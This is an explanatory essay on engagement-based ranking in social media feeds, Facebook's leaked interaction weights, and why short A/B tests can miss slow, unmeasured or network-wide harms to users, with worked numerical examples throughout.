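# Recommender systems and the harms that short engagement experiments did not show

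## What does it mean to rank a feed by engagement?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items, such as posts or videos, that each user sees. Facebook's Feed, TikTok's For You page, YouTube's suggested videos and Amazon's product suggestions are examples. On the large social platforms, these systems rely heavily on engagement, meaning any user behavior the platform can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Engagement-based ranking puts the items a user is most likely to engage with at the top of that user's feed.

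Platforms choose between versions of a ranking algorithm largely by experiment. They show a changed feed to some randomly chosen users for a short time and check whether those users click, watch and return more than everyone else. Critics say that algorithms that passed such tests did serious harm because they changed, over years, what people want, how they feel and how they see political opponents, and that no short test of engagement could have caught this. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked a large set of internal documents, made a version of this charge to the US Senate on 5 October 2021. She called engagement-based ranking "dangerous without integrity and security systems" and said that it was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia (MIT Technology Review, 2021).

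Facebook disputed this. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz (2021) for *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents. Some outside experts were also unconvinced. Dean Eckles, an MIT professor who had once worked on Facebook's feed, testified to a Senate subcommittee two months after Haugen. In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Eckles (2021) wrote that clear evidence of either broad harm or broad benefit from algorithmic ranking was lacking.

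### From a pool of posts to a feed

The machinery itself is fairly simple to describe. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divide it into four stages:

1. Moderation. The platform removes items that break its rules.
2. Candidate generation. A fast, rough filter cuts the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a short list that this user might plausibly want.
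3. Ranking. Machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each candidate, and the platform turns those predictions into one score per item.
4. Re-ranking. Further rules adjust the order, for instance so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen.

Most of the dispute concerns the ranking stage. The order of posts matters because people rarely reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only about 30% of the posts available to them. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, cites that figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

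To rank the candidates, the platform predicts what the user will do with each of them, based mainly on how similar users have behaved towards similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. The predictions are still poor for any single post. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the items they see, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are useful in aggregate, over many users and many posts.

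Ideally a platform would pick the whole ordering that does most for its real goals, such as revenue or the share of days on which people log in. It cannot search for that directly: a mere 100 items have more than 10^156 possible orderings, as Eckles points out. So engineers score the items one at a time and sort them. His testimony gives the usual form of the score:

score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + … + w_hide × P(hide)

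or, more briefly, score = Σ w_a × P(a), where the sum runs over every action *a* that the platform tracks. P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take the action if the item appears. The weight w_a is a number that expresses how much the platform values the action, and it is negative for actions such as hiding a post or unfollowing the poster. If we read each weight as points, the score is the expected number of points from showing this item to this person. Models supply the probabilities. People set the weights, sometimes by judgement and often with the help of experiments.

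Platforms calculate the ranking score in different ways. YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time, counting a video that the user ignores as zero minutes. In some newer systems, engineers assign values to past behaviours by rule, and a neural network then learns to output a score directly, without an explicit sum.

### One weight, two orders

Facebook's weights for 2018 are public because of the leak. In January of that year Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz reported the internal point system, in which a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, a message, a reshare or an RSVP was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to whether the people interacting were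 friends, group members or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, confirms the 5 points for emoji and dates them to 2017.

Facebook used these points to measure the success of the feed as a whole. Narayanan's best understanding, based on the leaked files and the company's own descriptions, is that Facebook also used the same weights to score each post. This is a natural reading, since a platform that counts 30 points for every comment will want to rank posts by the points it expects them to earn.

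This example compares two candidate posts for one user, with the weight on likes kept at 1. The probabilities below and the starting weight of 5 on comments are invented, but the weight of 30 is Facebook's.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| A stranger's political post | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

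With a comment weight of 5, the photo scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.225 and ranks first. If the weight rises to 30 and the user and posts stay the same, the political post ranks first, with 0.05 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.65 against the photo's 0.35. The two posts tie when 0.20 + 0.005w = 0.05 + 0.02w, at w = 10. The multipliers could restore the old order, but the one for friends would have to be nearly twice the one for strangers (0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86).

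A comment is also an ambiguous sign of value, because people comment on what they hate as well as what they like. Narayanan quotes a former Fox News social media producer who said that the team would "intentionally post content that would be divisive" to get comments.

Facebook later cut the value of an emoji reaction to one and a half likes, in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It made the same cut for reshares that year but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this made posts that bait people into commenting do even better, though he says nobody can confirm it without more documents.

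### How feeds came to work this way

In the 2000s, users of Facebook and Twitter followed accounts and saw their posts. At first, neither site had a button for resharing a post inside the feed. In later debates, a "chronological feed" means one that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without algorithmic ranking. Twitter stayed close to that model, with retweets added, until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016.

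By 2010 Facebook ordered posts with a formula named EdgeRank, which combined a hand-written score for how close the user was to the poster, a hand-set weight for the type of item (photos above text, for example) and a penalty for older posts. The resulting feed was roughly chronological, and Facebook soon replaced the formula with machine learning.

YouTube found early on that it was ranking videos by the wrong measure of engagement. In 2011 its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged. According to Business Insider, the team then found that people were hopping between videos. Clickbait thumbnails had spread because they attracted clicks. In a post of 6 September, YouTube (2012) told its creators that it had changed search and suggestions over the previous months to encourage people to spend more time watching. It explained that the old design had rewarded videos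 for attracting clicks, while the new one favoured videos that viewers did not abandon. Watch time was a better measure than clicks, but it was still a measure of engagement. The company also noted that households still watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had a lot of growing to do.

Facebook had two motives for its 2018 change. Publicly, Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and he said he expected time on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that users might eventually leave. CNN quotes an internal note from December 2017 whose author wondered how "rigorous research and science" could determine how much a like should count relative to a comment in little over a month.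 Facebook replied that the change was based on substantial research and that it had tested various versions before launch.

The most recent shift has been in which posts are candidates for ranking, more than in the ranking formula. TikTok, which ByteDance launched in 2016, fills its main feed mostly with videos from accounts the user does not follow. YouTube can recommend any video on the site, and X draws roughly half of its candidates from accounts the user does not follow, Moehring and colleagues report. Facebook and Instagram have moved the same way, although an outcry from users made Instagram undo some of its changes in 2022. In a feed of friends' posts, ranking can at worst choose badly among what the user's own contacts posted. When the feed can include posts from anyone, each post competes on predicted engagement against nearly everything else on the platform, and a creator's existing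 following matters much less.

### What an A/B test establishes

To find out whether any of these changes works better than the old version, a platform can run an A/B test. It randomly gives some users the changed product, keeps the others on the old one over the same period, and compares the two groups. Simpler comparisons can mislead, since an election or a school holiday may move the numbers between the weeks before and after a launch, and users who opt in to a change are keener than those who don't.

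Random assignment lets the comparison identify a cause. Y(1) is what a given user would do with the new feed, such as the number of days on which she opens the app, and Y(0) is what she would do with the old one. The treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across users. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same person at the same time. But if a coin flip decides who gets which feed, the two groups will be alike on average in age, mood, politics and everything else, including traits nobody has recorded. The control group's average then estimates what the treated users would have done without the change, and subtracting it from the treated group's average estimates the treatment effect. The error due to chance shrinks as the groups grow, and platforms have very large groups.

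The method assumes that one user's feed does not affect another user's behaviour, which is a shaky assumption on a social network. It also measures only the outcomes that someone chose to record, only while the test runs, and only relative to whatever the control group received.

Feed ranking can also affect politics, and an experiment can detect the effect when researchers measure political outcomes. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook randomly assigned more than a million Americans to a feed that ranked "hard news" from established outlets somewhat higher. A preliminary analysis, which Eckles describes, concluded that the change increased political knowledge, shifted policy preferences and raised turnout. The experiment compared this feed with Facebook's normal feed, so it doesn't show how the normal feed compares with a chronological one.

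In routine use, companies judge feed changes by outcomes closer to the business. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, the MSI change reduced time spent, slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. By the company's measures it had worked, although some staff were already warning that it made the platform angrier. Predicted engagement with each item thus determines the order of the feed, while each user's measured engagement helps the company decide which set of weights to keep.

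### More than raw engagement

Eckles testified that ranking at established platforms is "typically not aimed at simply maximizing short-run engagement", such as clicks or minutes. He said that platforms also use negative weights on hiding and unfollowing, signals of clicks that users later regret, and predictions of whether a user would call an item informative or important if asked. Facebook paid a panel of people to rate the items in their feeds. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube said it had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged partly by surveys. Inputs like these, other than engagement itself, are called quality signals.

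Eckles's best evidence is a leaked Facebook experiment in which staff gave some users a chronological feed. Those users spent more time on the site and brought in more revenue, so a company that cared only about short-run time and revenue would have switched the ranking off. But they also hid many more posts and saw far more of what Facebook counted as likely bad content, such as spam. The analysis was preliminary, and important details of the test are missing. The Facebook employee who wrote it also cautioned that the effects might reverse once people pruned their friends and groups or came to expect less of the site. Eckles disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter at the time and that Facebook had funded some of his research, but the result comes from Facebook's own staff and he states its limits clearly.

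Engagement is still central to feed ranking. Eckles noted that TikTok's formula apparently included neither negative signals nor survey data. Moehring and colleagues describe maximising predicted engagement as one of the most common approaches in the industry, and add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. In a leaked plan for one ranking experiment, Facebook staff proposed judging it by its effects on misinformation and inflammatory content as well as on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

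Platforms also rank by engagement because it gives them more data. Surveys and thumbs-up buttons yield little, while every viewer leaves a record just by watching. In 2016, the year of the shift toward measuring satisfaction, YouTube's researchers wrote that they trained their model on completed watches because they had orders of magnitude more of these than of explicit ratings.

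## How do platforms judge a change from a short test, and how often are they wrong?

Suppose an engineer at a video platform wants to rank videos lower when a classifier labels them as clickbait. She adds a term with a negative weight to the ranking formula. She picks a few values for the weight, mostly by judgement, because there are far too many possible formulas to test them all. The platform randomly assigns a small share of users to each version and keeps an equal share on the current ranking. A week or two later, she compares the groups on a list of metrics and takes the results to a launch review.

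The economist Cunningham (2023) models launch reviews at technology companies as a game in which engineers try to persuade a director, whose goals differ from theirs, to launch their features. If an engineer tests a dozen versions and shows the director only the one with the best result, part of that version's lead is probably luck.

The metrics also differ from stage to stage. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguished four levels at which a company can be said to "maximise" something:

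1. The ranking formula, which contains predictions such as the chance of a click.
2. The launch decision, which depends on changes in clicks, impressions (items shown) or quality scores over one to two weeks.
3. The team's goal for the next 6 to 12 months, which the company measures against a holdout. A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps off a change for months or years so that it can see the long-run effect.
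4. The company's headline numbers, such as revenue and daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use the product on a given day.

Our engineer's test belongs to the second level, and the company cares most about the fourth.

Platforms don't share a single launch rule. Ron Kohavi and co-authors recommended in 2020 that a team launch a change if at least one metric has improved significantly and none has significantly worsened, where "significantly" means by more than chance would usually produce. Cunningham objects that this rule can approve changes that look harmful on balance. If clicks rise by 0.3%, give or take 0.1, and daily active users (DAU) fall by 0.5%, give or take 0.6, the fall in DAU isn't significant. The team would still launch under this rule, although the best estimate is that the company lost more of what it values than it gained. He would prefer that firms agree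 on exchange rates between outcomes (say, 1% of DAU is worth as much as 2% of time spent per active user) and add up the effects. In practice, many teams are asked to raise one metric (the goal) without letting another (the guardrail) worsen beyond a set limit.

### Thousands of tests, most of them short

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of how platforms judge changes from short tests. It records what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities could agree on at a one-day meeting. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 (about 27 a day) and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft runs about 100,000 a year, and Meta has reported "hundreds of thousands".

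A typical test lasts between three days and three months. Social media companies can sometimes finish in under a week because people open their apps so often, while travel sites have to wait for people to book trips. In a 2019 survey of 13 organisations, most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

The participants all agreed that companies put long-term business outcomes first but cannot feasibly run ordinary tests long enough to observe them. A long test withholds a possible improvement from some users, requires engineers to maintain two versions of the product, and competes with other tests for users. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Companies give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier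 to measure.

Engagement predicts retention fairly well when platforms compare a ranked feed with an unranked one. Several platforms keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend substantially less time on the platform and return less often. Users in Twitter's chronological group, which dates from 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the leaked Facebook test that Eckles described, time spent rose instead, though the employee who wrote it up had warned that this might reverse.

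### Standing in for the long run

To judge a change's long-term effects from a short test, a company needs a surrogate metric, a short-run measure that predicts a long-run outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may track tumour size because survival takes years to measure. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on auditing such metrics, recounts that in 1989 the statistician R. L. Prentice set out conditions under which the effect on a surrogate can replace the effect on the real outcome.

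The simplest surrogate is the early value of the very metric the company cares about, for example DAU in week one as a stand-in for DAU in month six. People in the field call this an autosurrogate. The more ambitious version is the surrogate index, which the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang introduced in 2019. It has three steps:

1. Take past users whose long-run outcome Y is already known, and fit a model μ(S) that predicts Y from their short-run measures S, such as clicks, comments and return visits.
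2. Run the short test and use the model to predict the long-run outcome of every user in it.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

This estimate is right only if three conditions hold. First, everything the change does to the long-run outcome must pass through the short-run measures. Second, no hidden factor may affect both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome. People with a lot of free time click more this week and also come back more next year, so a model trained on their data will overestimate the value of a click. Third, the old relationship between S and Y must stay the same under the new change. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that if activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seventh day, which will raise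 the predictor but change its relationship to the outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose a platform's model predicts 0.1 extra active days in month six for each extra click in week one. A change fills the feed with clickbait, and each user makes two more clicks that week, so the model predicts a gain of 0.2 days. But users also come to distrust the feed, which no week-one metric records, and this reduces their active days by 0.5. The true effect is a loss of 0.3 days, although the model predicted a gain. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, a permanent change to an algorithm always violates the first condition, because it continues to affect users after the test has ended.

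Companies can avoid the problem of hidden factors by using past experiments, instead of data on past users, to check whether changes that raised clicks in week one also raised daily active users in month six. The workshop participants preferred this approach, but its results can be biased. If one group happens to contain more active users, it will show both more clicks and more return visits, even if the change had no effect. Cunningham points out that early and late results are strongly correlated even across tests in which both groups got the identical product. Splitting each experiment's users in two, and comparing early results from one half with late results from the other, removes the bias.

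A company also needs many long experiments to learn from, and most companies have few. Netflix is an exception. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers used 123 past tests to compare launch rules based on the old decision metric with rules based on a new one. The rules based on the new metric did better, and Netflix had since calculated that metric for 257 tests.

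Predictions learned from past users can be badly wrong. For 21 months, the music service Pandora randomly varied how many adverts its listeners heard, so researchers could check other methods against the true long-run effect. Many of the methods that relied on observational data gave inaccurate estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. Many participants at a workshop doubted that the assumptions behind surrogates learned from past users held on their own platforms. But two organisations that used such surrogates reported that launch decisions based on them largely agreed with decisions based on the long-run outcome.

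### The case that short tests work

A sign reversal occurs when a change looks good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the other way round. Most participants did not consider sign reversals a common concern. They thought published accounts exaggerate the problem because a reversal makes a better story than an effect that keeps the same direction.

Platforms had some evidence for relying on short tests. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. Google researchers found that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect.

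The most detailed study is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It re-examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, covering 1,098 changed versions, to see whether two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decisions as 63 days. As a surrogate for the 63-day result, it used a weighted sum of each user's daily values over the first 14 days. The decisions matched about 95% of the time.

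That number is high partly because most changes do nothing detectable, and a short test easily agrees with a long one about those. In the same study, 79% of the versions the short test would have launched were winners at two months, and it found 65% of all the winners. Together these percentages imply that roughly 96 of every 1,000 versions were winners at two months, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. The two-week rule would have found 62 of the winners, missed 34 and launched about 16 other versions that the longer test did not support.

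Still, the mistakes were mostly missed opportunities. Relying on the short test would not have led Netflix to launch any version that was significantly harmful at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed winners by running about 53% more tests, and that cutting the cycle from two months to two weeks allows up to 300% more. This assumes that extra tests cost almost nothing and that the extra ideas are as good as the first ones.

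I hesitate to apply the result to social media. The 63-day outcome is an average that includes the first 14 days, so the short test already covers two ninths of that period. Two months is also not very long.

 Effects that build up over many months would not show in either measurement.

### A month to reach halfway

Effects often change in size even when they keep their sign. A badge that Pinterest tested raised daily active users by 7% soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow, and in Pandora's experiment the effect of extra adverts after a year could be more than double the effect at two months. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang reported in 2015 on long experiments at Google that measured "ad blindness", users' learned habit of ignoring adverts. The effect of showing more or fewer adverts rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly following an exponential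 curve, but on mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks.

For social media, Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of a ranking change on DAU can have a half-life of around one month, meaning that it takes a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as Google's adverts, the share of it that has appeared after t days is

share(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

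This gives 15% on day 7 and 28% on day 14. A test that averages over its whole length does worse because it includes the early days, when almost nothing had happened.

| Length of test | Share of the final effect on the last day | Average share over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 8% |
| 14 days | 28% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 28% |
| 63 days | 77% | 47% |
| 180 days | 98% | 76% |

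A company that knew the half-life could estimate the final effect by multiplying the day-7 result by 6.7, but this would also multiply the noise. The precision of a test improves only with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect at 15% of its final size takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. Many slow effects will therefore look like no effect. The half-life is also a rough figure from people's experience, and it may differ between changes.

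### When longer tests overturned short ones

The workshop participants named three areas where sign reversals are more common. Aggressive monetisation in games brings in money at first but later drives players away. In pricing, Airbnb found that the time between booking and stay can distort early results. The third area, changes to content quality or relevance, is the one that matters for feeds.

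| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group | After one month, activity was up on most metrics, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout |
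| Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users gradually came back less often |

A short test could have led the company to adopt a bad change in the Facebook and Bing cases where the product got worse, and to reject a good change in the other two. YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time is similar to those two, because clicks dropped and retention later rose.

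Facebook's second test, the "minimal integrity holdout", is the most informative of the four because it lasted so long. Most of the early gain came from switching off two signals, one against clickbait and one against "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, the Wall Street Journal reporter. Neither workshop paper gives the size of the later fall. The YouTube figures are also second-hand. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, gave them for a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr.

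Notifications don't always follow this pattern. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without reducing engagement, by focusing on those that would change what a user did. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further cut that raised the click-through rate, although dropping the notifications least likely to be clicked will raise that rate almost automatically. Yan's *Push Notifications* explains that if a company sends too many, annoyed users eventually switch notifications off, and the company loses that way of reaching them for good.

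### Why quality signals are where it happens

Clickbait works because people can't judge it until they have clicked. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) announced a new classifier and explained that staff had labelled tens of thousands of headlines for whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated. Both tricks raise clicks immediately but disappoint readers afterwards. Cunningham thinks predicted engagement works well enough for jokes and photos, because there is nothing to find out about them later, but much less well for factual claims.

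Many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that engagement and quality scores were negatively correlated on their platforms. Cunningham shows what follows from this for ranking. Let e be a post's predicted engagement and q its quality score, both on a standard scale. Write ρ_e and ρ_q for their correlations with retention, and γ for their correlation with each other. In his model, the best prediction of how much a post helps retention is

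[(ρ_e − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρ_e) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Suppose ρ_e is 0.3, γ is −0.3 and ρ_q is zero, so that quality on its own does not predict retention. Quality still gets a weight of 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.10, compared with 0.33 for engagement. This is because, when two posts have the same predicted engagement, the low-quality one probably owes part of its engagement to trickery. A platform that adds the quality term will lose some engagement and keep more users.

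A change that eventually increases activity can reduce it at first. If demoting clickbait cut activity per visit by 0.5% immediately and eventually raised the number of visits by 1%, with the one-month half-life from above, total activity would be down by about 0.35% on day 7 and 0.22% on day 14. It would break even on day 30 and be up by nearly 0.4% by day 90. These numbers are made up, but the path is similar to the one Goodrow described at YouTube. Multiplying the day-7 result by 6.7 would have predicted a larger loss instead of the eventual gain.

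### How good is the evidence that reversals are rare?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often platforms misjudge a change from a short test. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, though they confirmed that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Companies can run much longer tests if they choose. By 2022, Facebook had kept adverts out of the feeds of one group of users for more than nine years, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media*. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months on changes to their algorithms.

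Long tests cover an unrepresentative sample of changes. Teams usually end a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important launches. They are especially quick to end tests of changes that look bad, so a change that would have recovered after three months may be dropped before anyone sees the recovery. If YouTube had stopped its test of demoting trashy videos at week three, it would have recorded the change as a failure, and nobody would have counted a reversal. Records of past tests therefore probably understate how often short tests reject good changes, while published stories may overstate how often short tests mislead in general.

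Microsoft's finding has a similar weakness. It includes only cases in which the result was significant in both directions, and slow effects often fail to reach significance in the time available. Many long holdouts also combine dozens of launches, making it hard to tell which one caused a change.

Much of the evidence is the shared experience of current and former employees of the companies. One of the organisers of the earlier workshop told Tech Policy Press, in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it took place off the record, which presumably made people franker but makes their claims harder to check. The two workshop papers also share authors and several examples, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The participants' view that reversals are rare is plausible for ordinary small changes. It is much less plausible for quality signals, where they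 themselves expect problems and where the known cases took between three months and two years to show up.

All of these tests, long and short, measure business metrics such as time spent, visits, watch time and revenue. A longer test of the same metrics corrects the mistake about clickbait because clickbait eventually drives users away. But a longer test may well favour keeping what Cunningham calls sensitive content, which includes abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, because demoting it often lowers retention. Harms that no business metric captures would not show up however long the test ran. Gizmodo reports that a Facebook employee's 2018 slideshow, "Is Ranking Good?", found that ranking had increased the time people spent on Facebook while fostering worse friendships.

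## How can such a test miss harm to users?

The platforms' tests missed the harm in the clickbait cases because they were too short, which is critics' usual explanation. But a longer test that measured only time spent would still have missed the worse friendships reported in the 2018 Facebook slideshow.

A test can miss harm because it ends before the harm appears, in which case a longer test would find it. It can also miss harm because nobody measures it, and a longer test would then only give a more precise estimate of the wrong outcome. These two failures are usually treated as one. Even a long test that measures the right outcome would miss some harms, because it compares individuals while the harm comes from a change in the whole network.

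### Harms that nobody records

Suppose a video app starts playing the next video automatically, and each user then watches 20 minutes more every evening and sleeps 10 minutes less (both numbers are invented). An A/B test of watch time will show a gain of 20 minutes after two weeks and again after two years, but neither result will show the lost sleep.

Business metrics reveal such a harm only if the people it hurts start to leave, as they did with clickbait. But a tired user may never connect her tiredness with the app, may want to stop and find it hard, or may stay because her friends are there. The harm may also fall on someone else, such as the target of a harassing post, who may not be in the test.

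Surveying both groups about sleep, mood or friendships may also miss the harm, because few users answer surveys and one ranking change probably has a tiny effect on anyone's mood.

### How many users does a test need?

Researchers usually express effects on mood or attitudes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies across people. A harmful effect of 0.1 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

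A standard formula gives the number of users that a test needs in order to find an effect of size δ. If the outcome has variance σ² and each group has n users, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By convention, a result counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the test needs a true effect of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

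n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Because δ is squared, an effect one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many users.

| Harm | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Mood falls by 0.1 SD | 1,600 |
| Mood falls by 0.01 SD | 160,000 |
| Mood falls by 0.001 SD | 16 million |
| A problem that 1% of users have becomes 5% more common | about 630,000 |

A short test can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a new feed lowers users' mood by 0.002 SD every week. After two weeks the effect is 0.004 SD, and a test would need about a million users per group to detect it. After a year the effect is about 0.1 SD, and roughly 1,500 users per group would be enough. A longer test therefore makes this kind of harm much easier to detect, provided that someone measures mood.

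Some effects also change direction over time. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would suggest that smoking keeps people calm and slim. The blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, from Shores of Academia, claims the same pattern appears in experiments on cutting down social media, where only short trials that left out mental health made cutting down look bad, but that reading is contested.

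Tests can miss small harms that add up. Even a test with a million users in each group would detect a change that lowers mood by 0.001 standard deviations (SD) only about one time in ten. A hundred such changes add up to 0.1 SD, and large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

The total reaches 0.1 SD only if all hundred changes do harm. If each were equally likely to help or hurt, they would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of around 0.01 SD in either direction. For the harms to accumulate, something must make the changes harmful on average, and selecting them by engagement could do so. Suppose that the effects of candidate changes on mood average zero, have a typical size of 0.001 SD, and have a correlation of −0.3 with their effects on engagement. If the company launches the half of its candidates that do best on engagement, each launched change lowers mood by an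 average of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.00024 SD (0.8 is the average of the top half of a standard normal distribution). A hundred launches then lower mood by about 0.024 SD, and it takes more than 400 to reach 0.1 SD.

This explanation depends on how engagement and mood are correlated across launches, and there is little public evidence about that. Platform staff have found that engagement and quality are negatively correlated across posts, which makes a negative correlation between engagement and mood across launches plausible but doesn't establish it.

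The company could solve this problem by keeping a holdout group off all hundred changes, but not by running each test for longer. The combined effect of the changes is much easier to detect than the effect of one. If the combined effect is 0.1 SD, the company needs survey answers from only 1,600 people in each group. If it is 0.024 SD, the company needs about 28,000.

A test can miss a serious harm if the harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of users have a problem such as an eating disorder, and a new feed raises that share to 1.05%. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The effect is 0.0005, so the test needs n = 16 × 0.0099 / 0.0005² ≈ 634,000 users in each group. All of them must answer a question about the problem, because the logs do not record it. If one user in fifty answers surveys, the platform has to ask about 32 million people per group. On a service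 with a billion users, the same rise means 500,000 more people with the problem.

An average can hide harm concentrated in a few users. If a change lowers the mood of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else alone, the average effect is 0.005 standard deviations, and the test needs 640,000 users per group to detect it. If the company knew who the vulnerable 1% were, it could test the change on them alone with 64 people in each group, though this would raise ethical questions.

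### One user's feed affects another's

The calculations so far assume that each user responds only to her own feed. On a social network she also responds to what her friends post, share and talk about, so one user's treatment can affect others. Statisticians call this interference.

A test that gives a new feed to a random 1% of users can miss harm that comes from a user's friends having it. Suppose having the new feed harms a user by 0.02 standard deviations (SD). Suppose also that, whether or not she has it herself, she is harmed in proportion to the share of her friends who have it, by 0.08 SD if they all do. During the test, that share is about 1% in both groups, so the harm through friends cancels when the groups' averages are compared. The test shows 0.02 SD of harm, although a full launch would cause 0.10 SD. Running the test longer or on more users would not close the gap.

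*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that users in the treated group on the Chinese video app Kuaishou share videos with users in the control group, which lowers the estimated effect. The remedy was to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version, so that more of the sharing stayed within each group.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a platform promotes half of its creators in a test, and viewers watch 100 videos in total whether or not it does. If the promoted half get 60 views and the others 40, promotion seems to raise views by 50%. But if the platform promoted every creator, the total would still be 100. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows that the bias can be positive or negative, depending on which viewers respond most to the promoted items.

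The errors can be large. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) collects examples from online marketplaces, including an auction experiment whose estimate was wrong by a factor of two and a simulated change to search and recommendations whose effect the test overstated by 50%. These are errors in commercial outcomes, and errors about harm may be larger or smaller.

### Creators adapt too

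A ranking change also affects the people who make the posts. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) gives the example of a feed that begins to favour pictures. A test on viewers can correctly measure how they respond but miss the effect on someone who mostly posts photographs. She gains exposure, and so a reason to post more photographs, in proportion to the share of her potential viewers who have the new feed. If only 1% of viewers are in the test, she will hardly notice the change.

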